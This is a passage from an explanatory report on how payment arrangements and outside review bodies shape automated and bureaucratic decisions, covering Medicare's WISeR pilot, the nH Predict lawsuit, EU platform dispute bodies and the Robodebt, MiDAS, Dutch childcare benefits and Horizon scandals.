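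This is a strong argument for reviewing expensive treatments, but a much weaker one for paying the reviewer a share of what it refuses. If doctors overtreat because they earn more that way, paying vendors to refuse treatment adds an opposite bias, and we have no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out for any particular patient.

CMS has begun to exempt doctors whose requests vendors nearly always approve, starting in Washington in July 2026. To qualify, a doctor needs at least ten requests and an approval rate of 90%. This should spare many careful doctors the paperwork. It also gives vendors a reason to refuse requests, because they earn no more fees from a doctor who is exempt. A vendor could keep a doctor with ten requests in the scheme by refusing two.

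The pilot was still running in November 2026. GAO, the audit office of Congress, had concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before launching it. In the summer, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end it, and efforts to remove its funding continue. CMS still plans to expand it, according to TechTarget. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among possible additions. Wrongly refusing cancer treatment could do harm that no later reversal would repair, so CMS should at least find out how many current refusals are wrong before it adds anything so urgent.

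### A target instead of a fee

An organisation can create the same pressure without a contractor or a fee. Private Medicare Advantage insurers receive a set amount for each member, so they generally benefit from spending less on care. Managers can give salaried staff the same interest by setting them a target.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, alleges that its managers did so with a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Families of former members filed the case in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, disciplined those who didn't, and used the tool to override patients' own doctors.

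If such a target applied to each patient, it would leave almost no room for judgement, because 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If managers measured the average instead, an employee with 50 such patients would have ten extra days in total. One patient who needed two weeks more than predicted would use up more than that, unless others went home early. The employee could have full authority to depart from the prediction and still be unable to use it often.

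UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that medical directors decide on coverage under Medicare's rules. This would be a good answer to the claim that software alone decided, but it is a weaker answer to the claim about the target, because a medical director can sign every decision and still know what length of stay the company wants.

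The families also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because 90% of the denials that members appealed were reversed. That is an overturn rate, which doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong about members who don't appeal. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of members appeal. That looks low compared with the government data described earlier, in which 18% of refused nursing home requests led to an appeal, though those were requests for admission, not decisions to end a stay. If the complaint's figures were right and applied to wrongful denials, appeals would reverse only 0.18% of them. By the formula above, the penalty would then have to be about 550 times the amount saved to remove the insurer's gain.

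No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract with members, whose policy documents said clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In 2026 the court issued a discovery order, which governs what evidence the families' lawyers may see. The most useful documents would show whether the 1% target existed, what happened to staff who missed it, and how often medical directors kept paying for care beyond the predicted date.

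### Officials who give way to avoid complaints

Heavy penalties for wrongful refusals can create the opposite problem, wrongful approvals. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), the economist Canice Prendergast modelled an official who decides whether to give people something they all want but not all should have. If managers rely on complaints to discover mistakes, they hear only about wrongful refusals, so the official's safest course is to give people what they ask for.

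Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose complaints expose 30% of wrongful refusals, random audits expose 1% of wrongful approvals, and the official suffers the same penalty for either mistake. If a claimant is honest with probability *h*, her chance of being penalized is 0.3 × *h* if she refuses the claim and 0.01 × (1 − *h*) if she approves it. She is better off refusing only when *h* is below about 3%, so she will approve a claim that she thinks is 90% likely to be fraudulent.

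Prendergast shows that an organisation may sensibly ignore some legitimate complaints, take longer over decisions, or bias its investigations against the people who complain. These responses look like bad service, but they give officials less reason to give way. A redress process that acts on every complaint could therefore make the original decisions worse.

The danger depends on who is complaining, though. Hospitals and specialist doctors know the rules, employ staff to argue with insurers, and stand to lose thousands of dollars on a refusal. A vendor facing a large penalty for each reversal might well approve their doubtful requests to avoid a dispute. Pike's agency faces people who often don't know that they can appeal. An official there who refuses an honest claimant is fairly unlikely to hear any more about it, so excessive leniency is probably the smaller risk. The best protection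 in either setting is to audit approvals as well as refusals, as the Social Security Administration and the food-aid programme described earlier do.

### Five ways to change the money

An agency that uses a contractor can change what it pays for. In the table below, the contractor knows whether each stop is correct, nobody reverses correct stops, and appeals reverse 20% of wrongful ones.

| Arrangement | Average income from a correct stop | Average income from a wrongful stop | Income from leaving a claim alone |
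|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of savings | £1,000 | £1,000 | £0 |
| The same, with clawback | £1,000 | £800 | £0 |
| Clawback and a £4,000 penalty per reversal | £1,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Clawback and a £9,000 penalty per reversal | £1,000 | −£1,000 | £0 |
| Flat fee of £50 per case | £50 | £50 | £50 |

Clawback is the easiest of these to add to an existing contract. An agency that pays a share of savings should have it, because otherwise it would pay for savings it never made. But clawback is a weak deterrent wherever few people appeal.

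A large penalty per reversal can deter wrongful stops, but the right amount depends on what share of the people affected appeal, which the agency usually doesn't know. If it sets the penalty at £4,000 on the assumption that 25% will appeal, and only 5% do, the contractor still gains an average of £800 from each wrongful stop. The penalty also gives the contractor a strong new reason to discourage appeals.

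A flat fee removes the reward for refusing people, but also any reward for working carefully. A contractor that earns £50 per case whatever it decides will tend to choose the decision that takes the least work. Under WISeR's rules that would be approval, because only refusals need a clinician. Innovaccer has already shown that a vendor can approve everything automatically. In Pike's agency, where the software stops claims by default, the easiest decision might be to leave them stopped.

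Charging the contractor equally for wrongful stops and wrongful approvals deals with both biases. The agency pays the flat fee, re-examines a random 5% of all decisions, and charges the contractor £2,000 for each wrong one it finds. Each mistake then costs the contractor £100 on average, whether or not anyone appeals. If Pike's claim has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, the expected charge is £70 for stopping it and £30 for paying it, so the contractor loses less by paying. An agency that thinks losing a home is worse than a wasted payment can charge more for wrongful stops. The contractor can also afford these charges far more easily than the hourly reviewer discussed earlier.

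This arrangement is expensive, because somebody has to decide 500 of every 10,000 cases from scratch. It also works only if the auditors are accurate and don't share the agency's wish for a particular answer. If they wrongly treat Pike's payroll record as proof of a job, the agency will charge the contractor for paying her.

The last option is to pay the contractor a fee that doesn't depend on the result for collecting documents and flagging doubtful cases, and have someone else decide those cases. In WISeR, CMS could pay the clinicians itself and let only them refuse requests. AHA asked for a change that would end the vendors' financial interest in refusals. This arrangement would nearly do that, provided CMS didn't reward vendors for the number of cases they flagged.

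Separation would still leave the decision-maker with some financial interest, since CMS wants to reduce spending and Pike's agency has a budget. But a salaried official gains much less from one refusal than a vendor that collects $4,170. For decisions that can cost someone their home or their treatment, separation combined with audits of both refusals and approvals looks like the best of these arrangements.

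That judgement rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, because no one seems to have directly tested one arrangement against another. WISeR would be a good place to do so. CMS could randomly choose some treatments for a flat fee, keep the 25% share for the rest, and have independent doctors check a sample of decisions from both groups. If vendors wrongly refused about as many people under both payment methods, the critics' main objection would be much weaker.

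## Review by bodies outside the organisation

Even a salaried reviewer inside the agency works for managers who have a budget. If Nora Pike takes her case to a tribunal, the judge gains nothing when the agency keeps her money, and the agency can't dismiss the judge for ruling in her favour. An outside reviewer can also question things that the agency's own staff have to accept, such as a rule that stops payment when a surname and date of birth match.

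But an outside reviewer starts with less information than the agency, which holds the payroll record, the fraud score and the model, and largely decides what to send. If the agency sends the tribunal a page that mentions only "undeclared earnings", the judge may not know that there is a payroll record to ask for. Alshehri (2025), in *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, analysed documents from British courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, and found that these bodies had trouble reviewing automated decisions because of too little transparency, gaps in the law and a lack of technical expertise.

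Technical expertise probably matters least in a case like Pike's. A judge can establish that she has no job by questioning her and writing to the employer, without knowing how the model works. Expertise matters much more when the data are right and the claimant argues that the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### Four kinds of outside reviewer

In Britain, people who are refused a social security benefit can usually appeal to a tribunal, which decides the case afresh. An ombudsman investigates complaints that an organisation treated someone badly or unfairly. Independent medical review is common in US health insurance, where doctors with no ties to the insurer decide whether it should pay for a treatment. Platform dispute bodies, the newest of the four, review social media companies' decisions about posts and accounts.

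| | British benefits tribunal | UK Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | US independent medical review | EU platform dispute bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Usually the insurer | Mostly the platform |
| Who chooses the body | The law | The law | Usually the state, or a rota | The user |
| What evidence it sees | The agency's papers, and the claimant's documents and testimony | Whatever it asks for, since it can compel documents and witnesses | Medical records, and anything the patient or doctor adds | What the user and the platform send, and public posts |
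| Whether its decision binds | Yes, unless a higher tribunal reverses it | No | Yes, on the insurer | No |
| Whether it can look beyond the case | Rarely, though higher tribunals set precedents | Yes, it can recommend wider changes | No | No, but its figures can reveal patterns |

None of these bodies can both make binding decisions and order the organisation to help everyone else affected by the same fault. An agency can obey each tribunal ruling but continue the practice that the tribunal ruled against, as Australian officials did with Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. An ombudsman can find the cause of a fault, but the government can decline to fix it.

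### How Europe lets users challenge platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people two ways to challenge a platform's decision without going to court. Both apply when a platform removes a post, suspends an account, cuts off a user's income from posts, or refuses to remove something someone reported. Platforms make many of these decisions with AI, but the dispute bodies' figures don't separate those from decisions by human moderators.

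Most people complain to the platform first. Article 20 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*) requires platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and a platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". Unlike the GDPR's right to human intervention, this rule applies even if a person made the original decision. Supervising the answers is a weaker duty than reading each complaint, so a platform might argue that it complies if a moderator approves the software's answers in batches of 100.

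Some signs suggest that platforms rely on software to handle internal complaints. *Rights without reach* (2025) describes a test by HateAid, a German group that supports targets of online abuse. HateAid reported 301 posts and comments that its lawyers judged very likely to be illegal, then made 134 internal complaints. In 2024, TikTok's response time was exactly 30 minutes for 76% of the complaints it received. That regularity suggests automation, although a system that releases human decisions on a timer could produce the same pattern. X answered 88% of complaints within an hour, and says that people oversee all of them.

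HateAid's complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Its sample is small and unrepresentative, and the complaints all concerned material that platforms had left up. Across all kinds of complaint, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years, according to European Commission figures reported by Stieffatre.

In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or send any evidence. Without either, a reviewer can only look at the same post again. The Commission has since made promises by Meta, which owns both platforms, binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

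Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to an outside body instead of complaining to the platform, or after the platform has rejected their complaint. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, lets them choose any body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. Users pay little or nothing. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision, and the user can still go to court. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in some cases, according to *How can I dispute a platform decision?*, a guide by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine certified bodies, which cover different platforms, languages and kinds of dispute.

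### Decisions on the merits and decisions by default

Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that checks whether platforms followed their own rules, gives the fullest recent figures in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. It made most of these decisions without seeing the disputed content. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

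| Type of dispute | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned on the merits | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The default figures for the three types are estimates from the rounded numbers in the centre's report. A default shows only that the platform sent nothing. Counting every default as an overturned decision would raise the overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%. The platform could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% of all decided disputes, if it was right in every default, to 88%, if it was wrong in every default.

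The type of dispute largely determines what the centre can see. If a platform leaves a post up, the centre can open the link itself. If it suspends an account, usually only the platform can show which post led to the suspension. Meta supplied that content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the user's profile description.

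The 59% overturn rate also depends on who complains. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes that the centre decided on the merits. Of all the disputes decided on the merits, 1,433 were about hate speech that platforms had left up, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in 70% of these. Without them, its overturn rate would have been 48%. Neither figure is a good measure of how often platforms are wrong in general.

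*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded. Here too, the rate was lower, at 72.1%, in proceedings where the body carried out a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo both work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that the system works.

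At the start of a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision at once, without a ruling. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, though one did it more than half the time and another in only about 2%. For a user whose post was removed by mistake, an early reversal is better than waiting for a ruling that the platform may ignore.

### What happens after the decision

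In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe that Facebook had removed an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre overturned the removal, and Meta restored the photograph in March 2026. The system should work this way, but three months is a long wait for someone who sells pictures online.

Many users who win get less than the photographer did. Appeals Centre Europe told platforms about more than 1,000 decisions in disputes from the three campaign groups, but it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. It doesn't receive consistent information about the rest of its decisions.

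User Rights measures compliance in two ways. The first is how often the platform ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended, which was 64.9% of the time overall, close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. This includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform only had to leave its decision in place. The second is how often complainants got what they wanted, which Eder and colleagues put at 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

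HateAid took 50 cases to four dispute bodies, and half were still undecided after at least 90 days. ADROIT, in Malta, decided none of its 11 cases, and the Austrian body RTR decided one of 14. Appeals Centre Europe, by comparison, took an average of 65 days over its decisions. In 20 decisions, the four bodies called for a platform to remove material, and about two-thirds of it was removed, though HateAid could not always tell whether the decision was the reason.

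Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that dispute bodies' decisions are useful even when they aren't binding. He says they push platforms to reconsider, and together reveal recurring faults that regulators can act on. The DSA requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and lists carrying out these decisions as one way to do so. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its disputes over hate speech, most of it in Slovak. That would be a useful lead for a regulator who suspected that platforms moderate smaller languages badly, but it does little for a user whose account stays closed.

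Making every decision binding could force platforms to restore accounts they were right to suspend, because so many decisions are defaults. If platforms had to restore all of the roughly 5,000 accounts in the default decisions on suspensions, and those cases resembled the ones the centre reviewed, about 1,750 people would recover wrongly suspended accounts. The other 3,250 would recover accounts that the platform had been right to suspend, some of them for threats or fraud. The number of wrongful suspensions could be higher, since platforms may be more willing to send the centre the content when they expect to win.

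A better rule would penalise platforms for withholding the evidence, because at present they have little reason to send it. Suppose a dispute body charges the platform €100 per case, and finding the post takes €20 of a moderator's time. Sending the post costs the platform €120 in total and may lead to a reasoned finding that it was wrong, while sending nothing costs €100 and leads to a default decision that it can ignore. The body can't charge more when a platform sends nothing, because the DSA caps its fees at its costs, so the pressure has to come from regulators. Regulators can argue that a platform that routinely sends nothing isn't engaging in good faith, and fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators have been negotiating common standards during 2026.

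### What each way of paying encourages

A reviewer can be independent of the organisation under review and still have financial reasons to favour one side. Taxpayer funding is the safest against this, because a tribunal judge earns the same whoever wins. However, the tribunal's budget doesn't rise automatically with its caseload. If a new fraud model doubles the number of appeals, the tribunal has to wait for the government to increase its funding, and the government may be reluctant to pay for more rulings against itself.

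The most obvious danger is that a reviewer may favour the organisation that chooses and pays it. A medical review company that often sided with patients might lose its contract to one that didn't. For many employers that fund their own health plans, US federal rules require the plan to contract with at least three review organisations and rotate cases among them, or use another unbiased method such as random selection. The rules also ban financial incentives to uphold denials. Rotation limits the employer's power to reward a friendly reviewer, but the employer still decides which companies get a contract.

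The DSA has the opposite arrangement, in which the platform pays and the user chooses the dispute body. Each body therefore needs to attract users, who presumably prefer one that finds in their favour. If one body sided with users in 70% of disputes and another in 50% of identical ones, well-informed users would go to the first. The second would have to side with users more often or accept less income.

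Capping fees at cost weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. A body with running costs of €2 million a year and a fee of €100 needs 20,000 cases a year to break even, and with only 10,000 it would be €1 million short. Individual staff can be better protected from the incentive than managers, who have to keep the organisation solvent. Coimisiún na Meán's *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) found that the centre's staff earn the same however many disputes they handle and whichever side wins.

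Platforms object to several parts of this system. CCIA Europe, a trade group for technology companies, points out in its *Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that platforms usually pay whatever the outcome. It warns of excessive fees, users shopping around for a sympathetic body, and people sending the same complaint to several bodies. It suggests charging users a small fee, refunded if their claim proves legitimate, and wants them to try the platform's own complaint system first.

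Platforms are better off paying a dispute body the same fee whether they win or lose, though the complaint about paying for cases they win is understandable. If they paid only when they lost, the body would earn fees from them only by overturning their decisions, which would give it a reason to do so. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, would have received no platform fees for the 1,193 decisions in which it upheld the platform's judgement.

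The worry that users will shop around for a favourable body is better founded. User Rights found against platforms in 72.1% of its substantive reviews, and Appeals Centre Europe in 59%. User Rights may be more generous to users, but the two bodies cover different platforms, and User Rights also decides whether content is illegal. Users can also have good reasons to prefer one body. HateAid sent only two cases to Appeals Centre Europe because the centre doesn't rule on illegality. User Rights agreed with HateAid in every case it closed, which could be because User Rights is generous or because HateAid's lawyers picked strong cases. Regulators could test whether one body is more generous by giving both the same random sample of a few hundred disputes that either could hear. The DSA already lets a platform refuse to take part if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has been resolved,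 which should stop users from trying one body after another until they win.

YouTube also objected that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data with it, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025). The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content, so the problem seems to have been solvable. YouTube still maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments.

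The centre's start-up grant came from a trust that Meta created and then gave up control over, and its first three directors were also trustees, so users might doubt its independence. Coimisiún na Meán was satisfied that the centre was independent of Meta and, after three unconnected directors joined the board, that it was also independent of the trust. The centre's decisions show no obvious favouritism towards Meta. It overturned 55% of Facebook's removals and 47% of Instagram's, compared with 49% of TikTok's. Where platforms had left content up, it overturned Instagram's decisions most often.

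### Meta's Oversight Board

The same trust funds the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions and which began work in 2020. The Board chooses a few cases from the appeals it receives. Its rulings on those cases bind Meta, but its wider recommendations don't (Dawn, *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*). In 2022 users sent it nearly 1.3 million appeals and it published 12 case decisions, so almost no one who appeals gets individual redress from the Board.

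The Board's recommendations affect many more people. It has made more than 300, and Meta has implemented 75% of them, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog post about the Board's own report. In that percentage, a small change of wording counts the same as a major change of policy, and Meta decides which recommendations to accept.

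Some of the Oversight Board's effects are measurable. After the Board ruled in 2022 on a post from the Iranian protests, the number of Instagram posts containing the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" ("death to Khamenei") rose by 29%. The Board also asked Meta to tell users more when it removes content at a government's request. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says notification rates then rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram in a year. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* attributes the improvement partly to the Board and partly to new regulation, so the Board's contribution is unclear.

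## From one corrected case to everyone affected

Suppose a tribunal rules in Nora Pike's favour. The agency pays her arrears and closes her file, but nobody repairs the matching rule. Next month the software will stop other people's payments for the same reason, and the people whose payments it stopped last year still won't have received their money.

Much the same happened on a far larger scale in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain. In each place, somebody showed what was wrong years before the institution corrected it for everyone. Most of the systems involved were simple software, not AI.

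### What it takes to correct a fault for everyone

The reviewer has to record why the decision was wrong. An entry such as "payroll record belongs to another person, matched on surname and date of birth" helps the maintainers find the faulty rule in a way that "appeal allowed" does not. The reviewer should record a cause even when the agency concedes before a ruling, because agencies have good reason to settle their weakest cases early. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), a study of four Australian agencies, found that the agencies made particularly little use of lessons from settled cases.

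Someone then has to decide how many such records justify an inquiry. One is enough in Pike's case, because unchanging software treats every matching record the same way. For a vaguer cause, they need to compare the number of reversals with the usual rate. If reviewers normally reverse two decisions a month because of out-of-date earnings data, six or more reversals would occur by chance in only about 1.7% of months. An agency that tracked 20 causes of similar frequency would have a false alarm about once every three months, which seems tolerable. The count would also understate the problem. If appeals exposed 30% of wrongful stops, as in the earlier example, six reversals would suggest about 20 wrongful stops.

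Whoever runs the inquiry needs the power to pause the system without asking a manager with a savings target. The pause can be narrow. Pike's agency could keep stopping claims for other reasons and suspend only the stops based on a matching name and birthday.

Suppose the agency then looks back and finds 240 past stops that rest on such a match. Reviewing them all at £60 each costs £14,400. If 90 were wrong and appeals had already corrected 27 of those, the look-back restores money to another 63 people, at a review cost of about £230 per person.

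Finally, the agency has to notify those 63 people and repay them. If its records show how much each person lost, it should send the money without asking them to apply. If it requires applications, the same obstacles that kept them from appealing will stop many of them from applying.

### Robodebt and the rulings nobody followed

Robodebt used a fixed formula, not AI. From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual totals their employers had given the tax office. If the totals didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. The department then demanded repayment of any benefits it appeared to have overpaid, based on those averaged earnings.

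For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then claim benefits in the second half and truthfully report no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden income in all 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits.

Officials had reasons for doubt from the start. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), legal advice from 2014 concluded that averaging would not be legal. According to a later Royal Commission finding reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a pilot suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

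The Administrative Appeals Tribunal then gave the department hundreds of warnings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. The department lost on this question in 79% of these cases. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was unlawful, and did so four more times that year.

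The department did not appeal against Carney's rulings. It accepted them for the people who had won but kept averaging everyone else's income.

Conceding the 431 debts was by far the cheapest course for the government. The refunds it eventually paid averaged about A$1,960 per person, so if these debts were of similar size, conceding all of them cost less than A$1 million. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions are public, and a defeat there could have ended the scheme. The government later wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

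Some people who should have read the rulings did not. The manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is fewer than three decisions a month for each employee.

Others knew more and kept quiet. The Commission found that the department's chief lawyer must have known the legal reasoning behind the scheme was highly questionable, but she did not tell executives to seek outside advice because she knew they didn't want it. Managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, so anyone who raised the problem was questioning the figures their superiors cared about most. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, two departments misled his office. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible, and officials never had the advice finalised.

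Carney lost his place on the tribunal in September 2017. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny, but it is unlikely to have encouraged his colleagues to speak out.

The department stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle further claims. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled the Ombudsman in 2017 and the other misled a department in 2015, according to an MP's statement, *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*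 (Chaney, 2026). Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that neither is likely to face trial, because the commission found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

### MiDAS and the people who never appealed

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, was a $47 million rule-based system for handling unemployment benefits. In October 2013 it began issuing fraud findings automatically. The state also ran it on old claims, some from as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

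The state later admitted that 93% of the findings that no human had reviewed were wrong. The state's largest review found a lower error rate, although the 93% figure is often quoted for the whole system. In August 2017 the agency finished checking more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 71%, and refunded $20.8 million (WKAR, 2017). The rate was presumably lower because staff had played some part in many of these decisions.

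In the Michigan review, seven in ten of the people who hadn't appealed had a good case. Appeal statistics can't show this, and it is rarely measured. The share will differ elsewhere, since few systems are as bad as MiDAS was, but the review shows that a lack of appeals is weak evidence that decisions were right. Medicare Advantage insurers would need other evidence to argue that patients who don't appeal mostly accept that the denial was right.

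The state also kept collecting money based on the disputed findings long after it stopped the system. The last of those findings date from August 2015, but Jason Doss, a Ford worker who says he was wrongly accused, was still losing a quarter of his pay in early 2017. On 3 February, the day after the state settled a federal lawsuit over MiDAS, the agency took another $196.36, according to Bridge Michigan. It had already taken more than $14,000 and said he owed nearly $70,000 more, most of it a penalty. A pause that covers only new decisions does not help someone whose pay is already being taken because of an old one.

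Less is known about individual officials in Michigan than in Australia. Claimants sued the agency in 2015, so its managers must have known of the allegations by then. If they had accepted the allegations, the agency would have had to give back whatever it had collected, and state law allowed penalties of up to four times the alleged overpayment.

The refunds were smaller than one would expect from those penalties. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it had reversed by May 2017, since in many it had never collected the penalty. Compensation for the harm took much longer. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action that claimants had begun seven years earlier, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024.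 If divided equally, the settlement would come to about $6,700, before legal fees, for each of the roughly 3,000 people described as plaintiffs in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

The settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Someone who lost a tax refund in February 2015 suffered the same wrong but could not claim. Michigan had been willing to search six years back for debts, and the same search could have identified everyone the state had wrongly accused.

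### The Dutch benefits scandal and a rule the courts upheld

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents pay part of the cost themselves. For years, it treated parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share as entitled to nothing. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid €200 of her share might have to repay all of it.

Many parents appealed, but the courts ruled against them. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. This kind of failure is harder to guard against than Robodebt, because an agency that was winning these cases and tracked only its losses would have seen nothing wrong.

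In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the authority, wrote a memo about a fraud investigation that had cut off benefits to the parents using one childcare agency. She concluded that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. In August the National Ombudsman also called for compensation for 232 families in the same investigation. Palmen's managers did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. Following the advice would have meant repaying the families and admitting that the authority's fraud team had gone too far, when ministers still wanted a hard line after a benefit fraud scandal in 2013.

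A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, lawmakers and judges had all contributed to the injustice. The government resigned the following month.

Of these four scandals, only the Dutch one involved machine learning. The authority used a model trained on past applications to choose which claims staff should check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. But the model doesn't explain most of what happened. People ran the investigation that Palmen criticised, and wrote and upheld the rule that turned small gaps in paperwork into enormous debts.

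The government decided to pay every recognised victim at least €30,000 to avoid years of argument about losses. By the end of 2025 officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The government told the senate that the average payment was about €40,400 and the total just over €1.7 billion (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures imply about 42,000 recognised parents, 60% of whom received the minimum.

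A flat payment is quick and spares people from proving every loss, but the whole operation has been very expensive. Its budget is €11.3 billion, according to a copy of the same answers on berthub.eu, or nearly €270,000 for each recognised parent. The budget also covers debt relief, help for children and former partners, and a large administration. Some parents are still claiming for further losses, and the Dutch government aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027.

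### Horizon and the evidence nobody disclosed

Horizon was ordinary accounting software, built by Fujitsu for British post offices. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for it. About 1,000 people faced prosecution, and only 50 to 60 of them avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Some 236 went to prison.

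Subpostmasters could not show that the software was wrong, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence. In 2010 staff from both organisations discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that news of it might damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing its figures.

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had supported prosecutions had known of bugs and failed to mention them. The Post Office asked the law firm that had handled many of its prosecutions to re-examine past cases, so the firm had to look for faults in its own work. People convicted years earlier did not see Clarke's advice until 2020.

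The public inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found in July 2025 that Fujitsu employees had known Horizon had bugs and that Post Office officials should have known. Both organisations had reasons to say nothing. Fujitsu had a large contract, the Post Office had been collecting the supposed shortfalls and prosecuting people over them, and every new admission cast doubt on more convictions.

Confidential settlements can also hide a fault by depriving other affected families of evidence that they are not alone. Martin Griffiths, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office had falsely accused, took his own life in 2013. The inquiry heard that the Post Office paid his widow £140,000 in stages and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*.

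A group of more than 500 subpostmasters won a £58 million settlement in 2019, most of which went on legal costs. In a very unusual step, Parliament quashed the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024, so people no longer had to appeal one by one. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that 611 convictions were quashed under the Act.

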